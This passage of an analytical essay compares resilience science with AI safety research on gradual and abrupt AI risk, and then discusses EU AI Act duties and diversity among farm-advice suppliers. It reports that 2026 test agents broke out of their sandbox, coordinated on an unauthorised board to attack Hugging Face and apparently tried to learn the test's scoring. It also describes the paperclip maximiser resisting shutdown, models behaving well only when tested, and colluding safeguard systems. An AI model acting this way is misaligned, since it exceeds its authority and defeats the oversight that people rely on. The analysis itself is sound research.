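After deciding which functions to protect, people still have to decide what to protect them from. Much AI safety research concerns abrupt disasters, such as someone using a capable AI to make a pathogen or developers losing control of an AI that pursues goals they never intended. Resilience researchers mostly describe ordinary uses of AI that each do little harm but together weaken a system until a moderate shock, such as a drought, breaks it.

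### Safety margins and shocks

One simple model can include both slow degradation and sudden catastrophe. Suppose a region experiences one shock each year, and its food supply collapses if the shock exceeds a safety margin, M. Shock sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so small shocks are common and large ones are rare. The chance of collapse in any year is then e^(−M/m).

| Safety margin | Average shock of 1 | Average shock of 2 | Average shock of 100 |
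|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 92% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 22% | 97% |

Slow degradation shrinks the margin and more powerful attacks or accidents enlarge the shocks, so each makes the other more dangerous. Doubling the average shock from 1 to 2 adds about 2 percentage points to the yearly risk when the margin is 8, but 17 points when it is 3.

Now suppose the margin shrinks from 8 to 3 over fifty years, by 0.1 a year, while the average shock stays at 1. The region has an 83 per cent chance of surviving the first forty years, so most such regions would look safe. If it does survive them, its chance of collapsing in the next ten is 29 per cent. People will probably blame a sudden collapse on that year's drought or cyberattack, although the region could have absorbed the same shock before its margin slowly degraded.

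The last column shows where the two groups of researchers disagree. When the average shock is 100, a wide margin hardly helps. A takeover attempt by a machine far more capable than people might belong in that column, whereas a faulty irrigation update belongs in the first. The value of resilience therefore depends on which shocks AI is likely to cause. In the model, shocks also arrive regardless of the margin, which would be wrong for an attacker who waits until a region is weak.

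### Many small harms and a trigger

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar distinction for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under her decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe abruptly. The standard thought experiment is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible. It gathers resources and stops people from switching it off, because both help with almost any goal. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

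Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040. In it, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices give hackers a way into national infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

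The scenario is a weak illustration of the hypothesis, because an attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that accumulation matters, Kasirzadeh would need a shock that a society would survive in 2025 but not in 2040. In the table's terms, she has changed both the margin and the size of the shock.

She considers the objection that past societies collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere within months. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but little evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most of the economies it disrupted recovered. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and answers that the complexity is realistic and is a reason for better monitoring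 and simulations. She leaves open where the thresholds are and how to calculate the risk.

Her mechanisms closely match those of resilience science: lost resilience, thresholds, feedbacks and cascading failures. She takes them mainly from systems analysis and doesn't cite Holling or Galaz. She does cite a 2009 paper on warning signs by Marten Scheffer and others, including Carpenter and Brock, who also modelled the effects of smoothing out bad years. Resilience science therefore influenced her work indirectly. Her detailed analysis covers the economic, political and military systems and leaves out farms, fisheries and forests.

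### Losing influence without a shock

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow process that needs no trigger. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people in these roles will lose out to those that don't. People's votes and purchases may also count for less, because money and power no longer depend on them.

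People as a whole could lose control even if no AI system planned it and each one did exactly what its owner asked. In the extreme case, people could no longer afford land, energy or food in a rich economy that had stopped producing for them.

Several parts of the argument resemble resilience science. Kulveit and colleagues want to monitor labour's share of US national income, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, as a sign of human influence. This share could serve as a slow variable. They also ask where the tipping points are beyond which people cannot regain influence. In a simple model they present, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. An official who watched only wages would be as badly misled as a fisheries manager who watched only Lake Michigan's trout catch.

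They also describe remedies that move a problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, the sewage plant kept a lake clear but hid its warning signs.

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Holling or Galaz. They suggest that systems ecology could help researchers understand how people and AI can live together, but do not develop the idea. Like the researchers who described the technological autonomy trap, they draw on the study of cultural evolution, so neither account confirms the other.

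Kulveit and colleagues' best real-world evidence comes from states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Such states are often less responsive to the public, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when the state no longer depends economically on its citizens, at least while people still staff the courts, the police and the army. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that AI, unlike oil money, could replace those people too.

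*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption needs defending, particularly if society is breaking down. A country with frequent blackouts and a shrinking economy might stop building data centres, which would slow the AI development that was harming it. This objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, because in that scenario the economy can keep growing while people lose influence.

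*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the two accounts as one risk. It defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of disruptions that weakens resilience until a critical event, and gives the example of AI taking people's jobs and leaving them unable to meet basic needs. Combining the accounts hides a practical difference, because emergency food stores might help a society survive Kasirzadeh's trigger but would do little for people who had permanently lost the income to buy food.

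### Where surveys of AI risk put the problem

The research that most directly links AI governance with the Stockholm work is a literature review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) found 1,781 documents in three databases and kept 86, including the 2021 article by Galaz and colleagues and the 2022 paper on farm AI by Tzachor and colleagues. From a quick first reading, they listed 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of it. They follow the EU's AI Act in defining systemic risk largely by the scale of its effects.

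Several of the sources match the mechanisms in resilience science. They include algorithmic monoculture, platforms on which everyone depends, systems too fast for people to correct, failures that spread through networks, and harms that build up too subtly for people to notice. But the environment appears mainly as something that AI damages, through pollution and energy use. No category covers farming or food supplies, and none of the sources is a slow ecological change that brings a system closer to a threshold. The search terms may partly explain these gaps, because they combined names for AI with phrases such as "existential risk" and "societal harm" but included no words for ecosystems or resilience.

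In their review, Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks often resemble climate change more than sudden events. They did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, so their conclusion describes how scholars write about AI. Kasirzadeh co-authored the review, and Schön and colleagues cite it, so these works support one another less than their similar conclusions suggest.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has much more official standing. More than 100 independent experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI. Both can develop slowly, and lost skills could make a society less able to cope when AI fails, but neither topic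 concerns natural resources such as soil, fish or fresh water.

According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the previous edition had a longer list that covered labour markets, unequal access to AI research, market concentration with single points of failure, the environment, privacy and copyright. The paper criticises that edition for not explaining how the risks were chosen or whether the list was complete. The list probably shrank because the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Single points of failure deserved to stay, since they are the closest link to cascading failures and matter more as more organisations rely on the same models.

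The 2026 edition also discusses societal resilience, including stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. This is close to the ecological sense of resilience, but the edition treats resilience mainly as a defence against AI. Galaz and colleagues also ask whether everyday use of AI weakens that defence.

### What resilience research adds and lacks

Some researchers already work on both sides. They include Seth Baum, who co-wrote the 2021 article, and some of Tzachor's co-authors, who are from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Johan Rockström, a former director of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, contributed to the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth's Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), the report covers AI in military decisions alongside climate change, biodiversity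 collapse, weapons of mass destruction and asteroids. Listing these dangers separately is a start, but further analysis is needed to show how one might leave people less able to survive another.

Resilience research is most useful for that analysis. If an AI attack closed a country's ports for a month, a security researcher would ask how the attackers got in and how to stop them. An ecologist would also ask whether the soil could support other crops, whether local fish stocks could withstand heavier fishing, and how much of the harvest depended on imported fertiliser. The same attack could cause minor disruption in one country and famine in another, and analyses that include only machines and institutions will miss part of that difference.

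Resilience science also suggests what to measure before a disaster. Slow variables, such as soil phosphorus or the age structure of a fish stock, can show that a system is losing its safety margin. Response diversity can show whether apparent substitutes would fail together. For AI, a researcher could give several agents the same unexpected instruction and record how many make the same mistake. If nearly all of them did, using agents built on different models would add little protection. Thresholds are harder to find, but even a rough range would help show when a few more years without visible harm are not good evidence of safety.

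Ecologists who rely on warning signs assume that a system, such as a lake, behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. AI safety researchers worry that a model could recognise a test, behave well during it and pursue another goal afterwards. Ten years of good test results would then be poor evidence of safety, however carefully researchers checked them for trends. Redundancy has a similar weakness, because a second AI system may catch the first one's accidental errors but fail as a safeguard if the two cooperate. To address these problems, researchers need to study the models' behaviour and inner workings, which resilience science has no methods for.

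Resilience science also has no theory of how AI's abilities will develop. This is partly an advantage, because the concern about uniform farm software applies to simple tools already in use, whereas gradual disempowerment requires machines that outperform people in almost every role. But an analysis based on today's farm software is little help in understanding a general-purpose agent that can learn new tasks, write its own tools and operate other companies' systems.

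Resilience researchers rarely offer probabilities. AI safety researchers sometimes do, and Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is one person's judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check it against. The number is still useful because other people can see how far they disagree with it and ask what evidence would change Critch's mind. Both are harder to do with a warning that AI "may" reduce resilience.

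### The agent incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 provide a rough test of the 2021 list of risks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests.

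Galaz and colleagues list five risks in their discussion paper, of which cascading failures and external attacks is the closest match to these incidents. They warn that interactions among AI systems can produce accidents nobody planned, and hundreds of agents joining an attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board fit that description well. The trade-off between efficiency and resilience is at most distantly connected, if developers saved time by giving agents more freedom than their safeguards could handle. The other three risks, algorithmic bias, unequal access and misinformation, do not describe the incidents.

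The 2021 account describes how the trouble spread in July 2026 more accurately than how it started. In that account, attackers are people who exploit a connected farm or company, and accidents begin with faults that travel through a network. In July 2026, the attackers were AI agents. A manager who used the 2021 list to check an automated irrigation system might look for weak passwords and faulty sensors, but nothing on the list would lead them to check whether the system itself could use its passwords to do something nobody had approved.

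AI safety research was clearly better at anticipating the cause of the incidents than the 2021 paper about farming, forestry and fisheries. Safety researchers had long warned that a system might exceed its authority because doing so helped it reach its assigned goal, and the paperclip maximiser is an extreme version of that idea. It would be unfair to expect the 2021 paper to predict the incidents in detail, since capable agents hardly existed then.

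Resilience science is more helpful on what happened next. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible, so the victim's independent monitoring mattered as a backup. Resilience researchers would also want to know why about 500 agents did not join the attack. If they refused, developers might learn how to make others refuse, but if they never learned of the attack, their absence from it is not evidence of diversity among the agents.

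The incidents happened during tests, so they show what agents can do but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. They did no known damage to ecosystems or food supplies. They are therefore poor evidence for the Stockholm argument, but they show that its list needs a category for systems that exceed their authority.

### Common ground with AI ethics

The overlap with AI ethics is much greater. Galaz and colleagues took the term "allocative harms" from research on fairness in machine learning, and they cite studies of policing and health care to explain how bad data can lead to bad farm advice. In one of those studies, published in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a program used by US hospitals judged how ill patients were by how much their care cost. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the program offered Black patients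 less help. Correcting it would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Farm software that treats yield as a measure of a healthy farm would have a similar flaw to the program Obermeyer and colleagues studied, since both optimise something convenient instead of what people need. Their study used records of real patients, but nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of farm software.

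Ethics researchers who write about labour study workers whom AI replaces and workers who make AI possible, such as poorly paid people who label training data. The 2021 list focuses on farm workers and small producers who use the technology or lose their jobs to it. Schön and colleagues' view of corporate power is similar to that of ethics researchers. They argue that environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few well-resourced companies and institutions receive the benefits.

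Ethics researchers usually ask who suffers and whether that is just, while resilience researchers ask whether the whole system keeps working. Fairness and resilience can conflict. A government that gives every farmer the same free forecast makes access fairer but also increases the chance that farmers all make the same mistake. Several forecasts of similar quality would serve both aims if their errors differed and poor farmers did not end up with the worst one. The 2021 list includes unequal access and the loss of resilience as separate risks, without discussing this conflict between their remedies.

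AI ethics has also paid little attention to nature for its own sake. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute links the scarcity of environmental topics in AI principles to a wider neglect of non-human beings. An ethicist who cares about a fish stock only because people eat it might accept replacing the wild fish with a farm. Resilience researchers might object that the farm is more fragile, but this practical objection would no longer apply if someone built a sturdier farm. Measuring resilience cannot settle the moral question of whether the wild fish matter in themselves.

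### Which risk should come first?

Researchers have argued publicly about how to weigh AI's present harms against a possible future catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, told CNN that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were less "existentially serious" than his own. A *Nature* editorial that year asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Kasirzadeh considers the split mistaken because present harms may be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. But some serious harms would never lead to a global collapse, and patients affected by a biased hospital program, for example, should get help regardless.

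Those who put acute risk first argue mainly that human extinction is irreversible, so nobody could learn from it the way a government can learn from a bad harvest. They add that AI is improving quickly while safeguards take years to develop, so there may be little time to act. In their view, even a small probability of extinction deserves great effort, because a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

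The calculation depends heavily on the probability of human extinction, which nobody can measure. If it is 0.001 per cent, the expected toll falls to 80,000, and other dangers may deserve more attention. Slow damage can also be irreversible, as when a species dies out, and preventing it can require early action. People may have to cut fertiliser use decades before a lake turns murky. These points weaken the idea that only acute risks are urgent, but a ruined lake is still a vastly smaller loss than the end of humanity, so the case for acute-risk research remains strong even if the probability is modest.

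The best argument for work on chronic risk is that people are already suffering and researchers can check whether a remedy helps them, as with the hospital program. This argument supports AI ethics research much better than it supports concern about AI and ecosystems, because no study has yet measured ecological harm from AI advice on farms.

Neglect is a better reason to study the ecological risks, because current methods of tracking AI harm could easily miss them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, uses safety tests, incident statistics and expert assessments to argue that real-world pressures from AI risks are growing. Its incident records come from an OECD monitor that relies largely on news reports, and a slow loss of crop variety would not make the news until a harvest failed. A topic can also be neglected because it is unimportant, but checking this with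 a randomised trial of shared farm advice would cost very little compared with training a leading AI model.

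## Rules and remedies that have been proposed

Slow damage can go unnoticed because nobody has a duty to look for it, and researchers have proposed several ways to create that duty. Galaz and colleagues (2021) asked for governance that adapts as ecosystems and software change. Schön and colleagues (2025) proposed four measures for the whole AI industry. In *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) asked governments, companies and investors to judge AI by its effect on the stability of the planet. In *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, Pérez-Ortiz (2026) described a way of designing AI around its effects on ecosystems and societies.

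| Proposal | Who would act | On what measure | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive governance, Galaz and colleagues | Governments, companies, investors | None specified | Not defined |
| Four measures, Schön and colleagues | Regulators, independent auditors, a global body, the public | Standard environmental figures and a systemic risk assessment | Costs to the environment and justice outweigh social benefits |
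| Earth alignment, Gaffney and colleagues | Governments and the UN, companies, investors | Three criteria, covering sustainability, fair access and trust | A foreseeable threat to the stability of the Earth system |
| Planet-centered AI, Pérez-Ortiz | Researchers, funders, conferences, regulators | Effects on the wider system, compared with doing without AI | A risk indicator crosses a limit chosen before launch |

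### From principles to duties

Galaz and colleagues' proposal that several authorities share the task is most practical for technical standards. They suggest adding wider risks to the standards for tractors and farm machinery, because existing standards for trustworthy AI dealt mostly with companies' internal procedures. Such a standard could, for example, require every fertiliser spreader to record what it applied and where. A water authority could then tighten local limits without waiting for a national AI regulator. But when authorities share a task, each may assume another is doing it.

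The German proposal is stricter and has four measures. It would require developers to assess a model's life-cycle impacts and systemic risks before releasing it, deploying it widely or building major infrastructure for it. Independent checks would replace self-reporting. A precautionary global framework would keep AI within planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how much pressure the Earth system can safely take. The fourth measure would open data, models and infrastructure to wider control and let people take part in decisions about AI.

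When a general-purpose model is released, it is too early to judge most of its ecological effects, because its developer can't know, for example, whether farmers will use it to set fertiliser rates. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that impacts depend on the context and the application. An assessment before large-scale deployment is more promising, since the regulator would by then know the crop, the region and the users. The regulator would still need to decide how much environmental harm to allow.

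Under Earth alignment, a strongly aligned system would meet three criteria throughout its life cycle: it would help people produce and consume sustainably, or at least not obstruct this; it would give people fair access to AI tools without concentrating power; and it would support trust and reliable information. Governments would consider labelling AI that could foreseeably destabilise the Earth system as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". Companies would have to report on their business models and social effects as well as their emissions. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *AI and sustainability* (2025) gives smarter logistics as an example of a rebound effect, since cleaner deliveries may lead people to order more.

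Alignment is a matter of degree, and Gaffney and colleagues don't explain how to score it. An irrigation platform might save water while tying farmers to one company, which would satisfy the first criterion and violate the second. The risk labels also seem too coarse for farming, because no single advice app threatens the whole Earth system. The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *ERI co-founder Owen Gaffney's new article calls for "Earth Alignment"* offers a clearer standard, which is that AI business models should fit a goal of halving emissions every decade, or cutting them by about 6.7 per cent a year. It is clear when a company misses that target, but the target covers only part of the first criterion. Two of the Earth alignment article's authors have ties to the industry. Galaz has Google funding, and Amy Luers works for Microsoft.

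Pérez-Ortiz's proposal comes closest to defining failure. Developers would map the system around a tool, write down how its output should change people's decisions, and compare the tool with simple rules or no AI. They would also test for correlated failures and rebound effects. After launch, operators would monitor the wider system and change or withdraw the tool if an indicator crossed a preset limit.

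She doesn't give values for these limits, and choosing them would be difficult. In the model lake, the clear state ends at a phosphorus inflow of about 0.074. If enriched soil kept raising the inflow by 0.001 a season for ten seasons after farmers stopped using the software, they would have to stop by the time the inflow reached 0.064 to keep the lake clear.

Pérez-Ortiz also makes a claim that she says evidence could refute. Where feedbacks are strong and people disagree about goals, she expects AI built for efficiency or a narrow objective, without regard for wider effects, to worsen instability more often than it reduces it. In her example of self-driving cars, she cites one estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21 per cent, and others that households would drive 2 to 47 per cent more. About 27 per cent more driving would cancel the saving, so on these estimates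 emissions could rise or fall. The paper doesn't compare a conventional and a planet-centered version of the same tool, which would test the claim directly.

### What the EU means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act already imposes duties concerning systemic risk, but it uses the term more narrowly than resilience researchers do. *Article 3* defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations.

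The definition doesn't name the environment, although the same article counts serious environmental harm as a "serious incident". Ecological damage could still qualify through its effects on people. A contaminated water supply would harm public health, for instance, but the gradual loss of wild pollinators would be harder to fit under the definition. Lawyers could also point to Article 1, which mentions environmental protection among the fundamental rights the Act should protect.

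In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix lists risks to the environment and to non-human welfare as examples of others to consider. Signatories must therefore consider risks beyond these four, but they can conclude that their model poses no systemic risk to ecosystems.

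A farm-management system could fall outside these systemic-risk duties even if half the farms in a country used it. Much farm software relies on small models built for one task, while the duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models. If the software uses such a model, the duties fall on the model's developer, who may know nothing about the farms. Resilience researchers look for systemic risk in the connections among users, so in their view even a simple program can create it.

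The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and the safe operation of water and electricity supplies. Farming is not a listed area, and the Commission can add uses only within areas already listed. Covering fertiliser advice would therefore probably require a change in the law.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). It did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, including those on systemic risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

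Environmental law still applies to farmers who follow an app's advice. The EU's Nitrates Directive, for example, generally limits nitrogen from manure to 170 kilograms per hectare a year in areas vulnerable to pollution. The limit protects water whatever software farmers use, but farms could still all make the same mistake while staying within it.

### How machinery law treats a sprayer

A sprayer that recognises weeds is a machine, so machinery law applies to it. The Omnibus removed machinery from the products that the AI Act's high-risk rules cover directly. The requirements will instead become part of the Machinery Regulation, according to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website. The National Law Review's list of products whose deadline only moved still includes machinery and does not reflect this change.

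In principle, manufacturers will no longer need two separate assessments, according to Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions, but the Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI requirements, so there could be a gap of more than eighteen months. The regulation already has some rules for machine learning in safety components.

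The unofficial guide *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists record keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents among the AI requirements to be added. If the AI Act's definition of a serious incident is added too, manufacturers of high-risk machines would have to report serious harm to the environment.

Machinery law also requires manufacturers to design sprayers so that they don't unintentionally expose the environment to pesticides. An inspector can test one sprayer for leaks and drift, but that test can't show whether ten thousand sprayers with the same software would all miss the same weed. These rules don't cover an app that only recommends a fertiliser rate, because it is not a machine.

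### Requiring more than one supplier of farm advice

To keep a region's farms from all depending on one source of advice, a regulator would have to find out how much of each crop's area each supplier advises on, which models and data the suppliers share, and how often farmers follow the advice. Counting brands would not be enough, because four apps may use the same rainfall forecast.

The hardest part is measuring whether suppliers make the same errors. The regulator could run each supplier's software on the same trial fields and compare the recommended fertiliser rates with the rates that turned out best. A wrong seasonal forecast affects many fields at once, so adding fields helps less than adding seasons. With ten seasons of data, an estimated correlation of 0.42 between suppliers' errors would have a standard error of about 0.27. Running the software on forty past seasons would reduce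 this to about 0.13, but only if the suppliers had not trained their models on those seasons.

The earlier example of 100 farms illustrates the possible benefit of using different suppliers. With shared advice, the farmers' decision errors had a correlation of 0.8, and the region's harvest had a standard deviation of 11.1 per cent. If two farms use different suppliers, the correlation between their errors is 0.8 multiplied by the correlation between the suppliers' errors.

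| Market | Correlation between suppliers' errors | Standard deviation of the region's harvest |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | – | 11.1% |
| Four suppliers, one with 85% of farms | 0.42 | 10.5% |
| Four suppliers with equal shares | 0.42 | 9.4% |
| Four suppliers with equal shares | 0 | 7.9% |
| Four brands selling identical advice | 1 | 11.1% |

The 0.42 figure comes from the test of language models as judges, because nobody appears to have measured it for farm advice. The table shows why a rule that merely required four suppliers could achieve little.

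Diversity also lowers average output if some suppliers are worse than others. Suppose farms that follow the best supplier average a harvest of 100, and those that follow the other three average 98. Equal market shares would lower the region's average from 100 to 98.5. With a correlation of 0.42 and harvests that follow a bell curve, the worst year in ten would improve from about 85.8 to 86.5, and the worst in a hundred from 74.2 to 76.7. If the other three suppliers' farms averaged only 95, the region's average would fall to about 96.3. The worst year in ten would then be 84.2, lower than with one supplier, and the worst in a hundred would barely improve, to 74.4.

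These figures exclude the cost of collecting the data and enforcing the rule. A quota would also force some farmers to use advice they know is worse. Pérez-Ortiz accepts that designing AI for robustness may make it less efficient at its task.

Regulators could start with milder measures than limits on market share. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has let farmers pass data from connected machinery to a competing service, which makes it easier to leave a dominant supplier. EU financial law requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers and consider the risk of relying on one they can't easily replace. A similar register for large farm-advice services would let regulators see where dependence is growing before they decide whether to limit any company's market share.

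### Small firms, missing metrics and lost benefits

Critics of the AI Act think it is already too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports complaints from small firms, start-ups and industry groups about overlapping duties and rules too complex for the risks involved.

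This objection is especially serious for a rule meant to increase the number of suppliers, because the rule could drive out small competitors. A €50,000 assessment would take 10 per cent of the annual revenue of a firm that earns €500,000, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns €500 million. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by basing the duties on how much land a service gives advice on, so that a new supplier with fifty farms would have little to file.

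The lack of metrics is a bigger problem for some proposals than for others. A regulator can measure phosphorus in a river or a company's market share. Gaffney and colleagues also want risk assessments to cover social cohesion and trust, which change for many reasons unrelated to AI. A company could reasonably object to being penalized for a fall in trust that an election or a recession might have caused.

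Strict rules could also delay tools that help the environment. Deere reported that customers using its camera-guided sprayer saved 59 per cent of their herbicide. If a farm that sprays 200 litres a year could save the same share, a two-year delay in approving the sprayer would mean 236 litres of avoidable spraying. The delay would be worthwhile only if the assessment were likely to prevent greater damage.

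Pérez-Ortiz would reduce this burden by matching the scrutiny to the problem. Software that turns wind turbines to produce more electricity has a clear goal and a measurable result, so ordinary testing would be enough. She would reserve the full process for problems where people disagree about the goal and don't understand how the system will respond. Weed-spotting sprayers probably fall in between. A regulator could first approve them for a limited area, with annual checks for weeds that the cameras miss.
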